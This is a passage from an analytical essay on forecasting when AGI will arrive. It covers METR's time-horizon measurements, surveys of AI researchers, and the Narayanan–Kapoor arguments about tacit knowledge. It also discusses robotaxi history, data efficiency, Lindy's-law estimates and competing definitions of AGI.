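METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. In the work that Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the team paid skilled professionals to do software tasks, timed them, and set AI models the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

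p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. (It has nothing to do with the β of the scaling law.) Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, in the form used by METR (2026):

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is eight hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. If the formula still held at 99%, that horizon would be less than five minutes, so a model that can often complete eight-hour tasks might be reliable only on very short ones. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks.

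The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. The AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

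Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. A later model would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two and a half years if the horizon doubled every 131 days, and in more than four years if it doubled every seven months.

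People who follow this measure closely have misjudged it in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

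METR's time horizon has become difficult to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, testers need tasks on both sides of it, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's David Rein said the result was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Shorter tasks had also been scarce. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 took place.

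Reanalyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different set of machine-learning tasks. The doubling time is similar, about five months, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

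Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changed with task length. Difficulty hardly rose as tasks lengthened from two minutes to 30, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

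*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of METR's measure on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised by the results.

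These results limit what the trend can predict. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Messier work may be advancing much more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on research work inside the companies. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too high. The trend is evidence about tidy software tasks, so a forecaster who uses it to predict a date for AGI also has to guess about progress on other kinds of work.

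Still, the trend suggests that new rungs do not make forecasting hopeless. METR's data begin with models from 2019, before GPT-3, and continue through instruction tuning, reasoning models and agents. Performance rose fairly smoothly across all these changes. An analyst could have extended the trend without knowing which method would come next, much as engineers for decades predicted the number of transistors on a chip without knowing how manufacturers would fit them in. However, Kwa and colleagues plotted the trend only in March 2025, so most of it describes models that had already been released. It also became steeper around the time reasoning models arrived, as one would expect if changes of method affect the rate of progress.

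Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In their September 2025 guide for AI as Normal Technology, they call technical capabilities more predictable than AI's effects on society. Their example is *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say its social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction.

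### The next rung, and the rungs after it

People can sometimes recognize what models lack long before anyone knows how to build it. Chollet said in 2023 that models needed to write programs for unfamiliar problems, and within three years they did, though not in the way he expected. Continual learning is now the most widely named candidate for the next rung. But identifying a candidate isn't enough to predict when models will reach that rung, and experts disagreed by years about when developers would solve continual learning.

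The number of rungs beyond the next one is harder still to predict, because they have not been invented yet. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They write that it would have been useful then to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The number also depends on the definition of AGI, so two forecasters could disagree about it even if they agreed on every future invention.

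### What AI researchers expect

In surveys, researchers estimate the date directly, without using the ladder's rungs. In the largest series, run by AI Impacts, some respondents estimate the chance that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by various years. Others estimate the chance that every occupation will be fully automatable. Grace and her colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

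| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys, was largely a more convenient version of methods that had been public for months, so researchers had probably underestimated what existing methods could do.

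The wording of the question changed the forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected machines to manage every task within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. If researchers had a firm view of how AI would develop, their answers should not depend so much on the phrasing or on where they come from.

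People who work on timelines full time revise their dates too. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November every member of the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their minds because METR newly estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

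Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, so these revisions are reasonable. But they show that the evidence only weakly constrains the date. When one uncertain estimate can shift an expert's date by a year or more, the date should come with a wide range.

### Does the argument about extinction risk apply to dates?

Narayanan and Kapoor made their fullest case against forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. It concerns the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is induction from similar past events, as when an insurer prices a policy using other drivers' accidents, but human extinction by AI has no similar past events. The second is deduction from a trusted theory, which works for asteroids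 because physicists can calculate the effects of an impact, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Such judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a record of accuracy put it at 0.38%. The experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

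A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is right about small risks, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Reliably showing that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the usual logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, the other common measure.

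This statistical objection mostly does not apply to forecasts of a date, because a forecaster who gives an even chance of AGI by 2040 is not claiming a tiny probability. People can also test the same forecaster on intermediate milestones, such as benchmark scores or the length of task that AI can complete, and get results within a year or two. The authors accept that forecasts of AI milestones are possible and useful, and that success at them is some evidence of skill.

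Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing theory applies better to predictions of AGI's arrival. One way to date AGI is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and ask when developers will be able to afford that much. Cotra's 2020 report used several versions of this method and gave a median of about 2050 for AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such estimates "far more tenuous" than those of asteroid research. Nobody knows precisely how much computation a brain performs, or whether an AI system would need the same amount.

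Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of arrival dates also require people to agree on what would count as AGI. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. They said that if they believed a comparable forecast about real AGI, they would support making a safe transition to it a global priority.

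The essay gives good reasons to distrust a precise date for AGI, especially one used to justify burdensome restrictions on people who don't share the forecaster's assumptions, but it does not show that nobody should forecast AGI. It sets a lower standard of proof for less burdensome measures, such as preparing for workers to lose their jobs.

### Why ignorance rules out confident late dates too

One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied to the essay on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how could Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably make things worse? The same reply applies to the ladder. Suppose nobody knows how many rungs remain. One of the possibilities is then a single rung, and the chance of AGI by some year T cannot be smaller than

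P(one rung left) × P(that rung leads to AGI by T, if it is the last)

Someone who gives 20% to the first factor and 50% to the second must accept at least a 10% chance of AGI by year T. A forecaster who is almost certain that AGI will come later needs strong reasons for setting one of the factors very low, and not knowing the number of rungs cannot be such a reason.

The sceptic who ruled out AGI by 2030 went further in October 2025 and put the chance of it within seven years well below 0.1%. The sceptic argued partly that AGI would need some method beyond language models, and that nobody could know how long its discovery would take. But if nobody can know that, the discovery might come soon. Even two factors of 5% each multiply to 0.25%, which is more than the sceptic allowed. A critic pointed out that language models had themselves gone from a paper or two in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams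 seven years later, which would have sounded absurd at the start. The sceptic answered that a lot of progress in seven years need not be enough for AGI, which is true but only shows that AGI might take longer.

Confident predictions of an early date fail for the same reason. Anyone who is 90% sure of AGI by 2030 must be at least 90% sure that all the remaining rungs, however many there are, will be in place by then, and nothing in the history of the ladder could justify that confidence.

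A forecaster who does not know the number of rungs need not treat early and late dates as equally likely, and may have other evidence that favours one of them. But if Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "serious long-term possibility" to exclude the next few years, they need evidence about the work that remains.

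## Does the ladder show that AGI is not imminent?

Nobody can count the rungs above us, so Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" needs other evidence. The obvious evidence to check is the dates when past rungs were reached. If new rungs arrive slowly, AGI can be close only if very few remain.

### How often do new rungs arrive?

Suppose the programmable computer arrived in 1945 with ENIAC, the stored program in 1948 with the Baby, machine learning in 1958 with Rosenblatt's paper, deep learning in 2012 with AlexNet, pretrained models in 2018 with BERT, and instruction tuning in 2022 with InstructGPT. Suppose also that rungs arrive at random but at a constant average rate, much as calls reach a telephone exchange. The number that arrive in a decade then follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of λ rungs per decade, the chance of exactly k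 rungs is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

From this it follows that

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

P(at least three) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Five further rungs arrived in the 77 years after 1945, so λ is 50/77, or about 0.65 rungs per decade. That gives a 48% chance of at least one more rung in a decade and a 3% chance of at least three. But someone might reasonably think that the vacuum-tube era has little bearing on a field with today's money and staff, and start counting at AlexNet in 2012. Two further rungs arrived in the ten years after that, so λ is then 2, and the chances rise to 86% and 32%.

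Both windows end in 2022, just as a rung was reached, which makes the rate look higher than it was. If the second window is extended to 2026, the result depends on whether agents count as a rung.

| Rungs counted | λ per decade | At least one in a decade | At least three in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the 77 years after 1945 | 0.65 | 48% | 3% |
| Two in the 10 years after 2012 | 2.00 | 86% | 32% |
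| Two in the 14 years after 2012 | 1.43 | 76% | 17% |
| Three in the 14 years after 2012, with agents | 2.14 | 88% | 36% |

If one rung separates us from AGI, the relevant column is "at least one", and if three do, it is "at least three". The same short list of dates therefore supports estimates from 3% to 88%, depending on where the count starts, what it includes and how many rungs remain.

None of these figures is a forecast, because they assume a constant rate, which fits the past badly. An analyst at the end of 1958 would have seen two further rungs in 13 years. At that rate, the chance of having to wait until 2012 for the next one was about one in 4,000, but the next one did come in 2012. An analyst at the end of 2011 would have seen two further rungs in 66 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more in the next eleven years was about one in 200, but three arrived. We can't tell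 from the ladder alone whether the burst since 2012 will continue or whether another gap of half a century has begun.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long climb because of tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea famous, wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist cannot explain how she keeps her balance, and an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom.

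Tacit knowledge is one reason expert systems failed, but it is much less of an obstacle to machine learning. Nobody can say exactly how people tell a leopard from a jaguar, but AlexNet learned to do it from labelled photographs. A learning system does need a record of people using the knowledge, and no such record exists for much of the world's work.

In Understanding AI, Lee makes this point by comparing data with computing power. A company can use the same chips to train a model on anything, but data about French literature will not help the model design a rocket. For about fifteen years, developers got text and pictures from the internet, almost for free, that people had produced for other reasons. Narayanan thinks developers have gained what they can from this source. "Learning from the internet is over," he wrote in slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*,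 and AI now "needs to learn by doing".

Second Thoughts lists some of the knowledge that is missing from the internet. Firms keep valuable knowledge as trade secrets, privacy rules restrict access to more of it, and nobody writes down most of "how we do things here". In the department store, a clerk may know that one delivery firm marks a sofa as delivered whenever its driver finds nobody at home. She has never told anyone, and nobody could learn it from the archive of complaints.

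*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by Dwarkesh Patel, describes a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel thinks this answer overlooks that people are valuable because nobody has to set up a training process for each small part of their jobs. The researcher could have trained a network for those slides, but another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and the biologist will soon have other small tasks. The researcher was proposing a solution from rung 4, but the biologist needed one from a higher rung.

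Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that some of the most valuable knowledge comes only from experiments on people, "ranging from drug testing to tax policy". This is true, and faster computers will not change it much. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however clever the person or program that reads the results. The need for new experiments limits how far AI can go beyond human knowledge, which is how the 2025 essay mostly uses the point, but it is a poor reason to think that AGI is far off. AGI in the book's sense has to do people's work as well as people do it, and doctors and economists have to wait for the same results.

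A similar reply applies to the store's unwritten habits. A new clerk doesn't know them either, but her employer still considers her competent because she will pick them up within a few weeks. An AI system could therefore count as AGI before it had learned the habits of any particular workplace, provided it could learn them about as quickly as she does. Tacit knowledge will delay AGI for long if developers can produce that ability only by first putting their systems through years of real work in one occupation after another, but not if they can produce it with data they already have or can generate themselves.

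### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the authors' main evidence that AI needs years of real work. In 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars for a car that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry got just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

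Progress then looked so fast that people working on it expected to finish soon. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that he wanted his eleven-year-old son never to need a driving licence, which meant the team had about four and a half years to finish. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public in 2020, eleven years after Google began the project, and the service grew slowly for some years. General Motors gave up on Cruise, its robotaxi company, in December 2024, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

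Most driving is easy, and the trouble comes from rare events. Laura Major, the head of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet was helpful, according to Tech Brew (2026). Motional built a system to search for the other data it needed, because the software learns nothing from a recording of one more uneventful trip. Some events were too odd for anyone to have simulated in advance, such as when Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot set aside for waiting vehicles and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

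Developers also had to show that their cars were safe, which is a separate task from making them so. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove it. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe, this chance must fall to 5% at the human rate, so

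n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to prove they were safe, even if none of them killed anyone. Companies and regulators did not wait for such proof and instead looked at minor crashes, which are far more common. But the calculation shows that part of the delay had little to do with how fast machines learn, because even a perfect driver would have needed the same number of miles to prove itself.

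Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Oh reported for Sherwood News. The company served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and had opened to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By late November its cars were driving six million miles a week with no one at the wheel, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. At that rate, they cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than a year.

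The growth has not been smooth. At the end of 2025 Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million rides a week within a year, but in mid-November 2026 it still reported "over half a million". Miles driven overstate how much passengers use the service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the regulator's data, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. On 11 November the state barred Waymo from its freeways. According to FutureSearch, the company suspended driverless freeway trips across the country within a week, then issued safety recalls for 4,488 vehicles.

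Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite most of this as evidence. Experts badly underestimated the work needed to build driverless cars, and even a company that has driven more than 200 million driverless miles has to withdraw from roads it thought it could handle. Google's project took seventeen years to reach half a million rides a week.

But the ladder measures the work each new task requires, and for Waymo a new city is a new task. Phoenix took more than a decade. Waymo can now sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, and where it takes longer, the cause is often that the city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo did nearly all of its learning before the first few cities opened, and the later ones took much less work. Someone extrapolating from its first decade would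 not have predicted this. A method that needs a lot of experience may look hopeless until it has enough, and then spread quickly.

Driving is also a harder case than most office work. A mistake can kill someone, the car must react within a fraction of a second, and the company needs legal permission to practise. If the store's agent sends a letter to the wrong department, a clerk can forward it. The essay limits its argument to important tasks that developers "cannot easily" simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. Many jobs include some tasks like that, but few consist entirely of them.

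On the other hand, driving is a single occupation, and Waymo raised $16 billion for it in one funding round in February 2026. Nobody will spend that much on each of the thousands of occupations that AGI would have to cover. If each one needed its own fleet and decade of data, AGI in the book's sense would be very far away. It can come soon only if most of the learning carries over from one kind of work to another, or if developers can generate the experience themselves.

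### Could AI learn most of it in a laboratory?

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed this possibility with Narayanan in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She described his view as a speed limit that the outside world imposes on AI in two ways. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be guinea pigs for a system that still has faults. Narayanan largely accepted the description, but added that programmers would not always have to write code for each unusual case. He said AI can learn to handle such cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations.

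Cotra asked what would happen if training in areas where data are plentiful, such as games, code and simulations, carried over to areas where they are scarce. She imagined an AI that had practised ten million times on video games and then needed only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. This could greatly affect how soon such an AI arrives. If each example takes a working day and a thousand firms take part, they can collect 10,000 examples in ten working days, but would need about forty years to collect ten million.

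Narayanan agreed that this was the thing to watch. He named several results that would count against his view:

- strong generalization from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations
- a real-world ability that developers had produced purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client
- an agent reliable enough to do somebody's shopping, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell
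- a general-purpose assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that could book flights and send emails well enough that people wanted to use it

He said the slow and expensive shopping agent would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also said he thought a long delay was most likely but "not logically required", so his claim about a speed limit is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

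Twenty months later, the evidence on his list is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is a striking example of learning from little experience. But its skill transferred from one game to another, and Narayanan had asked for transfer from games to open-ended work. In open-ended work, METR still finds models weaker when success requires judgement, and reliability has improved only slowly, although agents can now work for very long periods on certain tasks.

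Waymo's account of its methods, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), is also relevant to the list, and both sides can cite it. Its last lesson is that there is "no substitute" for driving with nobody at the wheel, because this reveals situations that simulations and human supervisors hide. Waymo has driven more such miles than its American rivals and benefits if investors believe the lesson, but the history of the field supports it.

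The same account describes tens of billions of simulated miles, far more than the cars have driven on roads. Replaying old recordings was not enough, because the other cars in a recording don't react to the software. In Waymo's newer simulations, if the software brakes, the simulated driver behind it brakes too, so the software can learn by trial and error without endangering anyone. Waymo also uses a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to interpret scenes the driving software rarely encounters, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Gemini learned about police officers mostly from text and pictures that had nothing to do with robotaxis. It is too slow to steer the car and provides only hints, but this is the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind, in the field that Narayanan and Kapoor chose as their example.

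Measured by distance driven, Waymo's software has learned mostly in a lab. Nobody outside the company knows how well it would drive if it had learned only there, and an experiment to find out would settle the matter.

Cotra had a further explanation for the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it. She suspected that AI lacked one or two particular abilities, namely noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples, and that reliability would follow once these reached the human level. People usually assume instead that developers have to improve reliability gradually with more and more data. If Cotra is right, slow progress on reliability so far is weak evidence about future progress, because the improvement could come all at once.

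### Teenagers learn to drive in hours

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, challenges the speed limit more directly. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If nature limits how fast anything can learn to drive, the limit must allow learning at least that fast. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 300,000 times as far, though most of those miles were driven for fares and were not strictly necessary for learning.

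On this view, today's systems need so much data because of how they learn, and better methods will need less. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates data efficiency in its forecasts. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming, without giving a reason, that data efficiency will never improve much.

The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair. A sixteen-year-old who learns to drive in twenty hours has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, what a ball rolling into the road means and how people behave when they are in a hurry. She also inherited eyes and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But this defence helps Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to. It suggests that general experience makes a specific skill quick to learn, and a pretrained model has general experience of a kind. It is still an open question whether text, pictures and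 simulations can prepare a machine to learn new skills the way childhood prepares a person.

Teenagers also make mistakes while they learn, and some of those mistakes hurt other people. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Society tolerates this because every driver has to begin as a novice, but it would not tolerate a company whose entire fleet drove like a sixteen-year-old. A more efficient machine learner would make fewer mistakes during training, but its developer would still have to convince regulators and customers that it was safe, and Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic would apply unchanged. The example of the teenager therefore addresses only the half of the speed limit that concerns learning.

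The book defines AGI by what a system can do, and a system may be able to do a job years before anyone allows it to. Caution by hospitals and regulators slows diffusion, but it delays AGI itself only if the work they forbid is the only possible source of the missing ability.

The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to social knowledge. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and the project asks how efficient a learner would have to be to extract something useful from them. It probably wouldn't have to be very efficient if the conversations showed how things turned out, but they usually don't. When someone asks how to handle a difficult employee, OpenAI never finds out whether the advice worked, and greater data efficiency can't make up for the missing outcome. An agent that worked for the same manager all year would see the outcome and could learn from it on the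 job.

The teenager proves that a brain using about as much power as a dim light bulb can learn quickly from little practice, but we can't infer from her when engineers will find out how to do the same. Throughout human history, people could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, yet they had no aeroplane until 1903.

### Does needing a new method mean a long wait?

Scott Alexander argued in May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, that AGI need not be far off even if language models never learn this way and AGI requires a new method. Many people conclude that it must be. Alexander first asks how new the method would have to be. Yann LeCun thinks that AGI may well use deep learning but not language models, while Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The sceptics Alexander discusses are therefore calling for an advance about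 as large as the language model or, at most, deep learning itself. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the language model to 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use.

He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a thing that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many again. The rule follows from assuming that we live at a random moment in the period between one advance and the next. If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one arrives within T years is

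P = T / (a + T)

For language models, a is 9, so there is a 50% chance of an advance of the same size within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, a is 16, so there is a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander observes that three to five years is also about how long many people expect AGI to take if language models are enough. Believing that AGI needs a new paradigm is therefore no reason to think it is far off.

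He adds that the rule probably overestimates the wait. Easy discoveries run out, but the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up computing power, which they now have. A laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a very large system. Alexander also expects the search for a better method to begin in earnest only when language models stop improving. Laboratories would then try the proposals they already have, and after some months of confusion, progress would resume.

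His conclusion is right but incomplete. An unknown number of rungs does rule out confident late dates, but the post doesn't mention that the same formula also allows for long waits. If there is a 25% chance of an advance within three years, there is also a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for one as large as the language model, and more than 48 years for one as large as deep learning. The chances of such advances within ten years are 53% and 38% respectively. These numbers don't justify ignoring AGI or being sure that it is coming soon.

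They also depend on which advance is used as the starting point, much as the Poisson figures depended on the window. Alexander's own list of landmarks ends with reasoning models in 2024, and counting from then would give an even chance of the next landmark within two years. His list also has a gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and the next landmark in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1968, a year after the perceptron advance, would have estimated about a 2% chance of waiting 42 years or more.

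Alexander's claim that a new method could catch up quickly relies on computing power that is already available. A better reply than pointing at the tails of his distribution is that the method may also need data that doesn't exist yet. Past methods could use data that already existed. The pictures for AlexNet were online, and people only had to label them. The text for GPT-3 was there before anyone had thought of the transformer. But if the missing method learns from long experience of real work, most of its data will still have to be collected, because hardly anyone has recorded that experience. A laboratory could give the new system as many chips as it liked in the first month and still have to send it out to work for years to gather that data, as Waymo did with its cars.

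Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from tacit knowledge supports their case most strongly here, because it gives a reason why the next rung might take longer to exploit than the last few did, without relying on a count of rungs. Alexander and the AI Futures Project can still reply that a new method might be valuable because it needs little data. A system that learned like a person could learn enough from the experience that a few thousand willing firms could provide within months.

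The minimum learning ability an agent would need is easier to judge from the point of view of the people teaching it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined an agent that learns on the job, but a hundred times more slowly than a human. Where a person needs to see a task five or ten times, the agent would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and its manager would have to correct a bad habit 200 times. No department store would tolerate that, so such agents would find few employers and gather little of the experience that might improve them.

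Another reader doubted that companies have much reason to hurry, because they replace their models every few months, and a customer whose copy had learned the business would have to start again each time. This would be less of a problem if the agent kept what it had learned in notes that its successor could read, and agents already do some of this. But notes can carry over only what the agent could put into words. Each new model would have to learn the clerk's knack for spotting a false delivery report from scratch, unless someone finds a way to pass on that kind of knowledge too.

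## Can a gradual rise in generality still bring sudden change?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the gradual rise in generality that nothing special will happen on the day a company builds AGI. They think people shouldn't need a definition to notice a momentous event, so the usual sceptical reply to claims that AGI has arrived, that nobody agrees on a definition, misses the point.

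Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable milestone, a nuclear explosion, and the bomb soon helped to end a world war. They expect AGI to have no such milestone, because no level of ability has special significance, and they expect the economy to be much the same the day after AGI is built. A government that started a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could not tell when it had finished or how much more it needed to spend. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, because the hundreds of thousands of specialists who work on AI in private companies are too many to keep secrets.

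### What a definition of AGI could rest on

The essay sorts definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and finds a fault in each kind.

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is based on impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be useful if anyone could apply it in advance, but whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what people let it do. For example, an AI system cannot replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large experiments on patients, which society should not do. Laboratory tests also cannot reproduce the messiness of real work well enough to settle the question beforehand. The definition therefore becomes usable only after AI has spread through the economy, which is too late for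 forecasting.

Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system really understands causes, or plans and learns as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe this, so they use behaviour as a substitute, as in Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Developers then build systems that pass such tests without having the internal qualities the tests were meant to detect. AI may also transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect.

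Most definitions are based on behaviour, usually benchmark scores. Such definitions are easy to apply, but they encourage companies to improve scores without making systems more useful.

The objection to impact also applies to the book's own definition of AGI, which depends on whether AI *can* do people's work. If nobody can test for this in a laboratory, nobody will know when it becomes true, which supports the claim that AGI will arrive without an obvious signal. It doesn't show that the change will be small or slow, because people can disagree about when even a rapid change began.

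### Why economic effects may lag

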